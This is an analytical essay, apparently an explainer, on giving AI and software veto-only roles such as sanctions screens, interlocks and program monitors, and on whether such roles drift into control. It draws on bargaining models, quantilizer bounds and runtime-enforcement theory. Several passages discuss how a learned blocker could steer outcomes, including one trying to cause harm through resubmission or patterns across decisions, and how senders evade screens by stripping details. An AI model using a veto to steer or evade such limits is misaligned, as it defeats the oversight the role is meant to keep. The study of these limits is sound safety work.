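# Veto-only roles for AI in high-stakes institutions, and whether they stay veto-only

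## What is a veto-only role, and where do machines hold one?

A veto-only role lets its holder stop a proposed action but not propose actions, choose between them or carry them out. The best-known early case is the tribunate of the Roman Republic, whose holders could annul the decisions of other magistrates. Machines now hold many such roles. An exchange's software halts trading when prices fall too far, a switch on a guard door keeps a press from starting while the door is open, and a bank's computer holds a payment when a name on it resembles one on a sanctions list. It has become more pressing to know how much influence these roles carry and whether they stay as designed, because institutions are starting to replace fixed rules with learned models and some researchers propose giving advanced AI a veto and no other power.

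### A payment and a screen

Suppose a bank clerk prepares a transfer to a machinery supplier abroad. Before the money leaves, software compares the names and addresses in the payment message with lists of people, companies and places under sanctions. The *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019), published by the Wolfsberg Group of thirteen large banks, describes this process as comparing one string of text with another. If the supplier's name is similar enough to a listed one, the software stops the payment and alerts a trained reviewer.

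The clerk here is the proposer and holds the initiative, the power to propose or start an action. The blocker is the screen together with the staff who review its alerts. The default outcome is what happens if the blocker stops the proposal and nothing replaces it. In the simplest case, the supplier goes unpaid and the money stays where it was. An override is a decision by an authorised person to let a blocked action go ahead. Overrides are routine in screening because an alert shows only that two strings look alike, and the reviewer needs more information to tell a true match from a false one. Resubmission means putting forward a new or changed proposal after a block. The clerk might send the payment again with the supplier's full legal name and address. A dishonest sender might send it again without the details that caused the block, and the Wolfsberg Group tells banks to watch any point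 in the process where someone could alter or remove information to get past the screen.

A hard stop is a block that the proposer cannot lift alone, as when only the sanctions team can release a payment. Some banks require two members of that team to agree. A stop is soft if the proposer can dismiss it, as when the clerk can click the alert away. Even a hard stop binds the clerk more than the bank, since the bank chooses the lists, sets how close a match must be, and may keep a "good guys" list of customers whose names keep causing false alerts. An entry on that list is a standing override, which someone grants once and which covers later payments too.

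### Four degrees of power

Advice is the weakest power a system can have over a decision. An advisory screen would attach a warning to the payment but leave the clerk free to send it. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, which discusses military uses of AI research, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that much of current AI ethics is advisory in this sense. They say that ethics statements and model cards (the fact sheets published with AI models) affect reputations but not decisions, and they want institutions to create a formal authority to halt a transfer or deployment. Their appendix illustrates the difference with a toy model in which *n* actors form a chain and each coordinates with probability α, making the enforceable share of responsibility αⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With six actors and α at 0.95, that share is about 13 percent. The model assumes that a binding veto raises it to 100 percent,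 but whether a real veto binds that firmly is an empirical question.

The next degree is blocking. Montesquieu gave the classic definition in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, a book of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He distinguished the "power of resolving", which is ordaining something by one's own authority or amending what others have ordained, from the "power of rejecting", which is annulling a resolution that someone else has taken. On his account, approval adds nothing to the power of rejecting, because to approve is only to declare that one will not reject. So when a screen passes a payment, this means only that the screen did not block it, not that the payment was endorsed. A screen that corrects the supplier's address by itself and sends the payment on has gone beyond a veto, because amending is part of resolving.

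Letting a veto player choose from a list, instead of only blocking a single offer, can give it much more power. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, model a proposer and a veto player who care about a single quantity, such as the size of a budget. The status quo is 0 and the proposer's favourite outcome is 1. A veto player whose favourite is 0.6 would accept 1 if it were the only offer, because 1 is closer to 0.6 than 0 is. The same player would take 0.6 if allowed to pick any value between 0 and 1. A player whose favourite is 0.4 would veto the single offer and end up at 0, but would get 0.4 if given the full range. They also show that a proposer who is unsure what the other side will veto may do best to offer the full range voluntarily, so a veto can turn into a power of choice without any change in the rules.

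Initiative is the strongest of the four degrees. A payment system with initiative would read the supplier's invoice, draft the transfer and start it. One product can also combine degrees. For example, a payment screen may put a hard stop on sanctions matches but only give advice about unusual amounts.

A veto-only role for AI differs from the reverse arrangement, in which an AI system proposes and a human may veto. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) examines the reverse arrangement, focusing on who inside and outside an AI company can stop a training run, a deployment or an agent that is already working. Like the work of Sahoo and his co-authors, it does not count warning or recommending as stopping. Evidence about one arrangement applies only partly to the other, because a person reviewing a machine's proposals has limited attention, while a machine reviewing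 a person's proposals can examine every one.

### Circuit breakers, interlocks and screens

A market circuit breaker stops trading when prices move past a set level, but it cannot buy or sell anything. The exchange chooses the level in calm conditions so that, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, nobody has to decide in a panic. The circuit breaker fits the definition badly in one respect, because a market-wide halt stops everyone's trades without examining any of them and so doesn't reject a proposal from any particular party.

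A machine interlock prevents an operation while some condition is unmet. For example, a press will not close while its guard is open. The interlock acts as a veto because it blocks a stroke that the operator tries to start. It is less like a veto when stopping the machine requires a separate action, such as applying a brake, or when the machine has no safe state, meaning it cannot be left stopped without serious harm, as with a ventilator that is keeping a patient alive.

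A compliance screen comes closest to the definition when the bank only declines to process a payment. US sanctions law often requires more. The FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, a chapter of the manual that federal bank examiners use, separates rejected payments from "blocked" ones. (The Office of Foreign Assets Control, or OFAC, is the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions.) If a payment serves a prohibited trade but no listed party has an interest in it, the bank rejects it. If a listed party does have an interest, the bank must execute the payment order and put the funds into a frozen account. The funds stay there until OFAC licenses their release, the target comes off the list or the sanctions programme ends. The sender cannot cancel or amend the order without OFAC's authorization, which rules out resubmission. The default outcome is also no longer the status quo,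 because the money has left the sender without reaching the recipient.

### Fixed rules and learned blockers

The traditional versions of all three devices apply a written rule. A screen's rule may use Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another. By that count, "Via Lorenzo Rocci 14" is two edits away from "Via Lorenzo Ricci 12", which is a different address, but much further from "Via L. Rocci, No. 14", which is the same address. A person can tell immediately which two match, and a language model usually can too.

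Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, used pairs like these to compare the two kinds of blocker. They took 689 organisation names and street addresses from the US sanctions lists, made four variants of each, and had conventional algorithms and language models score each pair's similarity from 0 to 100. Compared with the best conventional method, the larger language models cut false alarms by 92 percent and found 11 percent more of the true matches. The test was easier than a bank's daily work in some ways, because it left out the names of individuals, its ten countries all use the Roman alphabet, and another language model had helped write the near-misses. The reduction in false alarms is still very large, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

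The larger models were far slower, taking about three minutes for 400 comparisons that the conventional algorithms finished in roughly seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade, in which simple matching settles the clear cases and the language model gets only the uncertain ones. This design is sensible, and it means the language model handles exactly the cases that call for judgement.

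With a conventional algorithm, a bank that raises the matching threshold gets fewer false alarms but misses more true matches, so it can use the threshold to set how strict the screening is. Allen and Hatfield found that moving the threshold made little difference with language models, whose scores bunched near 0 and near 100. They reasonably count this stability as a strength, but it also means the threshold gives the bank little control over strictness. That now depends on the model's training and instructions, over which the bank's compliance officers may have little say.

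A learned blocker's criteria are also harder to state. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), from a supplier of sanctions data, describes a move from matching names to matching narratives. People usually explain which Stephen they mean by mentioning his school or a former partner, not his tax number, and language models allow screening software to use that sort of context. When a string comparison blocks a payment, the clerk can look up the matching entry and compare the spelling. The clerk has less to go on, in contesting the block or predicting the next one, if the payment was blocked because its circumstances resembled those of a listed person. In the bargaining model above, proposers begin to offer menus under this kind of uncertainty.

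A fixed screen sometimes changes daily as governments add names to their lists, but anyone can read the new names. An update to a learned model may alter its answers on payments that have nothing to do with the reason for the update, and the bank has to test the model to find out. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* acknowledges that a vendor need not hand over code, data or methods, so the bank may have to test without them. US bank regulators issued that guidance jointly in April 2026. It covers statistical models and the simpler kinds of AI. The regulators excluded deterministic rule-based processes, and they excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore doesn't apply to a plain rule or to a screen built on a language model, and banks must work out their own controls for whatever it omits. The OCC's *Model Risk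 Management* (2026), the national bank regulator's bulletin announcing the change, withdrew a 2021 statement on models in anti-money-laundering systems and promised a request for information on banks' use of AI.

### Why institutions like the role

When a bank installs software that can only block payments, people still decide whom to pay, how much and when, and they can explain the software's role in a sentence. This appeals strongly to institutions nervous about automation, which explains why a veto is often the first real power a machine gets.

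The other attraction is that a wrong refusal seems less harmful than a wrong action. Alexander Hamilton made this case for the American president's veto in *The Federalist 73* (1788). He granted that a power to prevent bad laws is also a power to prevent good ones, but argued that the harm of losing a few good laws is small compared with the benefit of stopping a number of bad ones. The contrast is sharper for banks. OFAC, in *If my financial institution receives a wire going to an embassy*, warns that a bank with reason to know that a transfer involves a blocked party will be held responsible if it does not take appropriate steps to block the funds. A mistaken stop brings no such penalty, but it takes staff time and delays the payment. Much of the harm falls on the customer, so a bank that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm of refusals.

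Hamilton's reasoning also holds only if the status quo is tolerable. A legislature can usually leave the law as it is for another year. Montesquieu thought the Roman tribunes' power was faulty because they could block the executive as well as legislation, and he blamed it for "infinite mischief". Executive work, he argued, consists mostly of momentary operations that cannot wait. A late payment for spare parts is a nuisance, but a late payment for a hospital's oxygen could endanger patients, and the screen processes similar text in both cases.

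### Three possible courses

A veto-only role can stay veto-only, it can grow into control, or people can bypass it until it no longer matters. Growth and bypass are both forms of drift, which is a change in what a role does in practice without a matching change in its formal terms.

For the role to stay veto-only, proposers must keep deciding for themselves what to put forward, blocks must actually stop proposals, and overrides must remain deliberate.

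In *The Tribunate*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau worried that a tribune's power would grow. He wrote that a tribune can do nothing but can prevent anything from being done, and is more powerful for it. By his account, the Roman tribunes usurped excessive power "by degrees", and that power ended up sheltering the emperors who destroyed the republic. He proposed suspending the office at intervals, so that each new holder would start from the power the law allows and not from the power the last holder had exercised. He admitted that no government had tried this. The Roman tribunes also held more than a veto. Mommsen's *The History of Rome* records that they gained a share of the right to propose laws, but they already had the right to assemble the plebeians and obtain decrees from them. Their growth built on this second power, which a machine that can only stop actions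 would lack.

Hamilton thought a president was more likely to leave the veto unused when it was needed than to use it too often, and noted that the British crown had not refused a bill for a very considerable time. He supported letting two thirds of each house override the president partly because a veto is easier to use when it isn't final. In banking, a sanctions screening program can keep running, with its formal role unchanged, and still lose its veto over a particular name. The law firm Winston & Strawn describes programs that suppress later alerts for a name once somebody has marked a match as false. If the sanctions then change, the false match may become a true one, and the program won't stop it.

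These courses can be hard to tell apart from outside, because the blocker may let through 99.9 percent of proposals in any of them. The proposals may be sound, the proposers may have learned to offer only what the blocker will accept, or the blocker may have stopped catching anything. In their work on human vetoes, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that better evidence is whether anyone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation, and how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was needed. For a machine's veto, a large number of changed proposals may mean either that errors are being caught early or that the proposers have begun tailoring proposals to pass the screen.

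## How far can a system that can only say no steer the outcome?

A veto can change a decision without being used, because a proposer who expects a refusal will offer something else. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) built the standard model of this effect in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In the model, a body such as a school board proposes a budget that local voters accept or reject in a single vote. The board alone decides what goes on the ballot. Voters cannot amend the budget, and if they reject it, spending falls back to a level set in advance by law.

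### One offer and one veto

Suppose there is one blocker instead of an electorate, and place the possible outcomes on a line with the status quo at 0. The proposer wants 10, the blocker wants 3, and each prefers outcomes closer to its own favourite. A refusal keeps the status quo, which is 3 away from what the blocker wants, so the blocker will accept anything from 0 to 6. The proposer knows this and offers 6. Without the veto the outcome would have been 10, so the veto has moved the result by 4 with no refusal on record. If the blocker wants 6 instead, it will accept anything from 0 to 12, so the proposer offers 10 and the veto changes nothing.

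The veto protects the blocker who wants 3 but leaves it no better off than if nothing had been proposed, since 6 is as far from 3 as 0 is. The blocker who wants 6 gains from the change, but would have gained as much without a veto.

These results depend heavily on the default outcome. With the default at 2, a blocker who wants 3 accepts only offers between 2 and 4, so the proposer must settle for 4. With the default at −4, the same blocker accepts anything up to 10, and the proposer gets everything. As Romer and Rosenthal put it, the proposer's offer is a threat, and the threat grows as the default gets worse. Their example is a highway department that must demolish an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a new one even though every voter would have preferred a cheaper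 one. In Oregon, school districts whose voters refused a budget fell back on a sum tied to spending in 1916, which in many districts was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, the districts with the lowest fallback would spend the most.

The harm a refusal would cause has no effect on a screen that only compares names. A learned blocker that weighs consequences would avoid some harmful refusals, but proposers could then get more past it by making refusal more harmful, for example by submitting a payment an hour before its deadline.

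### How much selection a veto allows

The proposer in that model knows exactly what will pass. The opposite case is a proposer who ignores the blocker and keeps putting forward the same mix of proposals. Each outcome x is proposed with probability P(x), and the blocker accepts it with probability a(x). The approval rate α is the sum of P(x)a(x) over all outcomes.

Suppose a block leaves the status quo in place and ends the matter. If x is proposed with probability P(x) and the system allows it with probability a(x), then x happens with probability P(x)a(x). Since a(x) is at most 1, the system can't make any proposal more likely to happen. It can only make the status quo more likely, by the share of proposals it blocks, 1 − α. The system can therefore prevent all change, but it can't make a particular change happen more often than proposers suggest it.

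The limit is looser if proposers draw again after every block until something passes. Outcome x then passes on the first attempt with probability P(x)a(x), on the second with probability (1 − α)P(x)a(x), on the third with probability (1 − α)²P(x)a(x), and so on. These probabilities add up to P(x)a(x)/α, which is at most P(x)/α, so the blocker can multiply the chance of an outcome by up to 1/α. For an outcome that makes up 2 percent of proposals, the limits are as follows.

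| Approval rate | Highest chance without resubmission | Highest chance with resubmission | Average submissions per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2% | 2.002% | 1.001 |
| 50% | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| 10% | 2% | 20% | 10 |
| 2% | 2% | 100% | 50 |

To reach these limits, the blocker has to approve x every time and be strict with everything else. At an approval rate of 10 percent, it approves about 8 percent of the other proposals. At 2 percent, it approves none of them, so proposers have to keep submitting until they propose x, which takes fifty submissions on average. Few institutions would tolerate that many per decision. Capping the number of attempts also limits the steering, because the chance of x in *n* attempts cannot exceed *n* times P(x). With three attempts and an approval rate of 10 percent, the chance of x rises from 2 percent to at most 5.4 percent. A minimum approval rate would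 limit the multiplier directly.

The approval rate in the formula is the share of submissions approved, not the share of cases. A bank that counts by case will record a 100 percent approval rate if every case eventually passes, no matter how many refusals came first.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found a bound of the same kind for a proposed type of AI system called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer takes a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might perform, ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few percent, instead of searching for the best possible action. Taylor showed that picking from the top 10 percent has an expected harm at most 10 times that of the ordinary distribution, and picking from the top 1 percent at most 100 times. A blocker that passes only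 the tenth of proposals it ranks highest, facing proposers who resubmit until one passes, produces the same distribution of outcomes as a 10 percent quantilizer. The same bound therefore applies to the blocker, and it covers any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody thought to measure. Even a blocker that is trying to cause a certain harm cannot do so if no proposal would lead to it. If people's unfiltered proposals would cause the harm once in a million decisions, a blocker with a 10 percent approval rate can raise that to at most once in 100,000.

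Taylor's work also shows that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and in repeated games. Repetition causes the same problem for a blocker. At an approval rate of 50 percent, it can at most double the chance of any one outcome, but over ten separate decisions it can make a particular sequence of outcomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times more likely. If harm comes from a pattern across decisions, such as always passing one supplier's invoices and delaying its rival's, a limit on each decision does little to prevent it.

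### Proposers who learn what will pass

The bound assumes that P stays the same, but proposers who learn what passes will change it. In the Romer–Rosenthal example the approval rate is 100 percent, so P(x)/α allows no steering. Yet the outcome is 6 and would have been 10 without the veto. The formula is correct for the proposals that reach the blocker, but the veto had already steered the outcome by changing what the proposer submitted. Measuring that effect requires knowing what people would have proposed without a blocker. Doctors who request fewer services because a reviewer might refuse them change P in this way, as do traders who sell early because they expect a halt.

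How proposers adapt depends on how well the blocker can judge what it receives. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies a blocker that often cannot judge proposals. In the main example, the proposer has eight options. An option worth x to the proposer is worth 2 − x to the blocker. The values of x are random with an average of 1, and about 86 percent of options benefit both sides. The blocker can evaluate the proposal one time in four. The rest of the time, it knows only that the proposer picked this option from a larger set, and it has to guess why.

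If the blocker always approved proposals it could not evaluate, the proposer would too often submit the option that was best for the proposer alone. If it always refused them, the proposer would submit only options good for both, and the blocker would do better to approve. Neither policy is stable, so in equilibrium the blocker approves unevaluated proposals about 17 percent of the time. The proposer offers something good for both sides in 84 percent of cases, but only 34 percent of proposals pass. Both sides would do better if the blocker were offered one of the eight options at random.

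A low approval rate is therefore weak evidence of steering. P(x)/α is a ceiling, and a blocker comes near it only if it can tell proposals apart. A blocker that refuses two thirds of proposals at random makes all changes rarer in the same proportion. If proposers resubmit until something passes, the final mix is the same as it would be without a blocker. Better information makes the blocker's refusals more selective, and Ali, Mihm and Siga find that it can also make both sides better off, mainly because more good proposals pass. They also find that a broad menu can help an uninformed blocker, while a narrow one can lower the chance of agreement below that of a single offer.

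Commitment gives a blocker more power than information does. The blocker that wants 3 ends up with 6 only because it cannot credibly refuse an offer slightly better than the status quo. If it could bind itself in advance to reject everything except 3, the proposer would offer 3, since 3 is closer to 10 than 0 is. A blocker that can commit this way can get its favourite outcome if the proposer prefers that outcome to no change. Ali, Mihm and Siga find a related effect, in which a blocker that commits to a rule refuses some proposals that would benefit both sides to get better ones.

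Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, prove a lower bound on what a committed blocker can achieve. An agent examines several candidate solutions and proposes one, which a principal can only accept or reject. If the principal announces a suitable threshold in advance and accepts only proposals above it, its expected payoff is at least half of what it would get by searching the candidates itself. To set the threshold, the principal needs to know how its own payoffs are distributed but nothing about the agent's. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) surveys later work that proves similar guarantees for some problems in which the agent proposes a set of items. The principal must be able to measure what a proposal is worth to it, which the blocker in the cherry-picking example usually cannot do.

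Software is well suited to commitment because a program with a fixed threshold applies it even when an offer is tempting. The influence then belongs to whoever set the threshold or, if the veto system is a learned model, partly to whoever trained it.

### Refusals that carry reasons, edits or threats

A proposer who gets reasons with a refusal learns what to submit next, not just that one proposal failed. When President Obama vetoed H.R. 1777, he added that he would sign it if Congress sent it back with his concerns addressed. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) opens with this message as an example of a veto that is also a request. In the bound, such advice can raise P(x) from almost nothing to near certainty. If a compliance model rejects a contract and attaches acceptable wording, and the staff paste it in and resubmit, the model has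 written that part of the contract, although the records show only a refusal followed by an approval.

Suggestions have this effect only if proposers act on them. Fuad Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested a setting where the proposer could ignore them. Three copies of a language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, each represented a group and tried to get the best payoff for it. One copy made the only offer, and a single no vote left all three groups with a fallback payoff. Before the offer, the representative whose group stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan could request a specific plan. In all 60 games of the final experiment, it requested one that would leave every group better off.

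Fuad Ali ran each game twice, once showing the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan and once without those counts. In the 60 games without the counts, the proposer put the plan a representative had requested to a vote 4 times, and a different plan that benefited everyone 2 times. With the counts, those figures rose to 17 and 14. Across both versions, the vetoes stopped all 83 offers that would have left a group with fewer points, and all 37 offers that helped everyone passed. In one game, the fallback was worth 42 points to the representative that made the request. It asked for a plan worth 58, received an offer worth 33, voted no and kept its 42.

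The veto prevented every loss here but could not secure the better plan, as in the Romer–Rosenthal model. Each game allowed only one offer, so the blocker could not punish a proposer for ignoring it. A model that sees many proposals from the same people has more leverage, because they have to deal with it again. Changing the proposer's display also helped the blocker more than its own request had, which suggests that some of the missed agreements came from poor reasoning about votes rather than hard bargaining. Picking one of the four plans at random would have put a plan that benefited everyone to a vote half the time.

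The power to edit removes the bound. Montesquieu counted amending as part of the power of resolving, and a case from Wisconsin supports him. The state's legislature passed a budget with a two-year increase in the amount that school districts could raise. According to a Wisconsin Legislature (2025) brief, Governor Tony Evers used a partial veto to delete words and digits, which moved the end of the increase from 2025 to 2425. Nobody had proposed a four-century increase, so P(x) was zero, but it happened anyway. The state's supreme court upheld the veto by four votes to three. Scott Bauer of the Associated Press reported that no other state lets governors create new meanings by striking words, numbers and punctuation, and that in most states they can only remove or reduce spending amounts. Republican lawmakers responded by proposing a constitutional amendment for the November 2026 ballot, according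 to Godar (2026), in *Wisconsin court affirms governor's authority in controversial budget veto*. Software that deletes passages from a document and sends on the rest has the same kind of power, even if its designers think of it as a filter.

A blocker can influence a proposal before it is made by threatening a veto. Kartik and colleagues discuss economist Steven Matthews's 1989 model, in which the blocker can send a message without penalty before the proposer makes a single offer. Blockers whose favourite outcome is close to the status quo threaten a veto, and the proposer responds with a compromise. The others signal that they will go along, and the proposer asks for everything it wants. The threat influences the offer only because the proposer doesn't know the blocker's preferences. Some blockers who threaten a veto still refuse the compromise, so the threat is not empty.

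### When the proposer is unsure of the blocker

Uncertainty often strengthens a veto, because a proposer who might face a refusal has a reason to concede more than necessary. Kartik and colleagues find that the proposer does best by conceding even the full range if blockers with favourites near the status quo are more common than those with favourites near 10, and some would prefer no change. If favourites near 10 are more common and the proposer cares only about the average result, the proposer does best by offering only 10.

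A blocker can therefore lose influence by being known as agreeable. In most of the literature on delegation, people get more freedom as their interests come closer to those of the person delegating. Kartik and colleagues find that a blocker gets less, because a proposer who expects agreement has less to fear from a veto. Being predictable can also reduce a blocker's influence. In one of their numerical examples, the blocker's favourite averages 4.5 on the scale used here. As the proposer's uncertainty about it shrinks to zero, the lowest option on the menu rises to 9, the most that a blocker known to want 4.5 would accept.

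People may therefore concede more to a learned blocker whose criteria are hard to state than to an equally strict published rule, but those concessions may not benefit anyone. The veto player in these models chooses from the menu according to its own interests, whereas a bank's staff who over-comply with an opaque screen may be giving up things that neither the bank nor the law wanted them to.

Repeated offers complicate this, because the proposer learns something from every refusal and the blocker knows it. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner study a proposer who can keep making offers indefinitely. A patient blocker may refuse an offer it prefers to the status quo to get a better one later. In what economists call skimming, the proposer starts with a high offer and lowers it after each refusal. If the blocker's favourite outcome could lie anywhere in the range, including at or below the status quo,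 a patient blocker ends up with roughly what it wants, and the power to make offers is worth much less than it seemed.

The proposer has a counter-strategy called leapfrogging. Suppose the proposer wants 10 and thinks the blocker wants either 4 or 6. Skimming ends at about 8, the most that a blocker who wants 4 will accept. The proposer could instead start with an offer just under 2. A blocker who wants 4 accepts it. One who wants 6 refuses and waits for an offer of 10, which is slightly closer to 6. The refusal rules out the tougher blocker, so the proposer asks for 10 and has no reason to come down, and the blocker knows that waiting longer will gain nothing. In the model, leapfrogging works better than skimming if the proposer thinks the blocker is more than 75 percent likely to want 6.

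Compared with skimming, leapfrogging leaves the blocker who wants 6 worse off, with an outcome 4 away from its favourite instead of 2 away. The blocker who wants 4 does better, with an outcome of about 2 instead of 8. In the more general version of the model, both patterns can be stable under the same conditions. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner conclude that norms, meaning shared expectations about who will give way, can determine whether being able to make repeated offers helps or hurts the proposer.

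A fixed rule passes any offer within its limit, even when a rejection might bring a better one, and this shifts the gains from resubmission to the proposer. If a rule passes anything up to 6, a proposer who knows nothing about it can start at 10 and come down in small steps until an offer passes. The result is 6, the same as if the proposer had known the rule from the start, so free resubmission removes whatever the blocker gained from the proposer's uncertainty. A dishonest sender can search in the same way by removing one detail at a time from a payment message until it passes.

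A learned model could in principle hold out for a better proposal, as a human veto player does, if it kept a record of earlier submissions and its training had given it preferences about the final result. Operators can test for this by submitting the same proposal once as a first offer and once after several refusals. A model that judges each proposal on its merits will make the same decision both times.

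## What can blocking guarantee, and when must a system also act?

A veto can rule out some outcomes completely, however little it can steer. Computer scientists have worked out which ones, because operating systems and firewalls rely on software that watches another program and stops it before it breaks a rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved that a monitor that can only watch and halt can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens, such as a user opening a file without permission. The proof applies no matter how cleverly the monitor judges what it has observed, so it covers a learned model as well as a fixed rule.

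### What a halt can enforce

Schneider treats a run of a program as a possibly endless sequence of steps. Before each step, the monitor either allows it or ends the run.

The monitor observes only the current run, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares this run with others that might have happened. Rules about leaking information often require such a comparison. Whether a loan decision reveals an applicant's medical history depends on whether a different history would have changed the decision, which cannot be determined from one run.

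The monitor also cannot rely on future steps. Suppose the steps so far break the rule, but one more step would make the run comply. The program might stop before taking that step, so the monitor has to reject the run now. Let P(τ) mean that a run τ obeys the rule. For the monitor to enforce the rule, if P(τ) is false for some finite run τ, then P(τσ) must be false for every continuation σ.

The monitor also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, so if P(σ) is false, P must already be false for some finite opening part of σ. If a run breaks a rule only by going on forever without some required event, there is no step at which the monitor could halt it. A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property, which means that every run that breaks it reaches a point after which nothing can undo the violation.

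Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, which might stop downloaded software from leaking private data. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". After the first read, it stays in the second state and halts the program at any attempt to send. This works only if the monitor intercepts every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be hard to find. A payment screen has the same weakness if staff can pay a supplier through a system the screen doesn't cover.

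Halting a program early never violates a safety property, so several monitors can each hold a veto over the same program, and it will obey all their rules. A monitor that halted every program before its first step would enforce every such rule, but it would also make the programs useless, and safety properties don't measure usefulness.

### Why a deadline does not help

Computer scientists call a rule that something good eventually happens a liveness property. One example is the rule that every valid request is eventually served. No finite wait breaks this rule, because the program might still serve the request at the next step. If a monitor halts the program while a request is waiting, the program will never serve it.

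Schneider illustrates this limit of blocking with a seller and a customer. Once the customer has paid, a monitor can block everything the seller might do except deliver, but it cannot prevent the seller from doing nothing. Similarly, a screen that stops an insurer from paying bad claims cannot make it pay good ones.

Schneider shows later in the paper that halting a program cannot enforce a maximum waiting time measured in seconds, even though such a limit is a safety property. If no valid request may wait more than 60 seconds, a run in which one has waited 61 seconds has broken the rule for good, which is what makes the rule a safety property. But time alone can break the rule, and the clock keeps running after the program stops. Halting does enforce a limit of 60 program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps, but the request still goes unserved.

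*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this observation into a general test. It separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. A rule is enforceable by halting only if every violation happens at an action the monitor can prevent. A ban on logging in for three time units after a failure passes the test, because the monitor can count the ticks and refuse logins until three have passed. A rule that every request gets a delivery within three time units fails. The monitor must allow the request and the first three ticks, since a delivery could still arrive in time, and it cannot prevent the fourth tick. Basin and colleagues also show that a computer can run the test in advance for any rule that a finite-state machine can express.

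A monitor could turn a request away at the start if it predicted that nobody would serve it in time. Schneider's definition excludes such forecasts, and he left open how much power they would add. A learned blocker can make these forecasts, so it could stop some harmful sequences earlier than a monitor that only reacts. But turning a request away leaves it unserved even when the forecast is right. Some forecasts would be wrong, and the blocker would then turn away requests that someone would have served on time.

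### Monitors that suppress, insert and edit

Halting a whole program is a crude veto. A bank that finds one bad payment refuses it and processes the rest. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares four kinds of monitor with increasing freedom to change what a program does. A truncation monitor can only halt the program. A suppression monitor can also drop single actions and let the program continue. An insertion monitor can halt the program or add actions of its own, and an edit monitor can both drop and add actions.

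They require that a monitor's output always obey the rule, and that a run that already obeys the rule have the same effect as it would without the monitor. Without the second requirement, which they call transparency, a monitor could enforce any rule by ignoring the program and always producing the same harmless output.

A login rule shows what suppression adds to truncation. Suppose users must log in with authentication, but a program first attempts an unauthenticated login. A truncation monitor can only allow the login or halt the program. If it allows the login, the authenticated one may never follow, and if it halts the program, it may cut off a user who was about to log in properly. A suppression monitor can drop the first login and let the program continue. If the authenticated login follows, the monitor passes only that one, which has the same effect as passing both.

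Ligatti and his co-authors illustrate what insertion adds with the San Francisco cable car, where passengers may show a ticket before or after boarding. When someone boards without showing one, the monitor inserts the act of showing it to the driver. If the passenger shows the ticket later, the repetition does no harm. A suppression monitor cannot enforce this rule, because it would have to turn away passengers who would have shown a ticket after boarding. An insertion monitor, in turn, cannot enforce the login rule, so neither power can replace the other.

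An edit monitor can ensure that a transaction takes effect only as a whole. In a market where customers must pay for the apples they take, either before or after taking them, the monitor holds back the first action and releases both when the second is attempted. More generally, it can hold back each action while letting the program continue as if the action had taken place, then release the actions when the whole sequence is legal. For programs that always finish, this method enforces any rule that can be checked one run at a time.

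The method weakens when programs may run forever. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker show in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that edit monitors can then enforce "renewal properties". A rule is a renewal property if an endless run is legal exactly when it keeps returning to points where everything so far is legal. All safety properties qualify, and so do some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor enforces that rule by holding everything back until the audit happens. The rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens does not qualify, because a program might always open a new resource before closing the previous one, and the monitor could then never release what it holds.

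A monitor can also hold actions back only if nobody outside needs to respond to them. It cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to really send it. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if a program needs a real result from each action before it takes the next, and may attempt actions in any order, all four monitors enforce only safety properties, so the extra powers add nothing. The monitor has to let through every action of a legal run as it comes, so it can never wait to find out whether a run that starts badly will become legal.

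Knowing something about the program relaxes this limit. If every program closes its files before it exits, a truncation monitor can let a program open one, even though the open file temporarily breaks the rule. Likewise, an institution that trusts its proposers to finish what they start can let a blocker allow some steps it would otherwise have to refuse.

Truncation and suppression fit the definition of a veto-only role. The market monitor nearly fits, because it releases only actions the customer proposed, but it also controls their timing, as an escrow agent does. The cable-car monitor has initiative, because it carries out an act nobody proposed.

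### Blocking early enough

Factory engineers study a similar problem, in which nobody can prevent some of what the equipment does. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), survey a theory they founded, in which a supervisor watches a system and can disable controllable events, such as starting a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. The supervisor cannot make any event happen. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, explain that the founders chose the word "supervisor" because engineers normally use "controller" for something that forces events.

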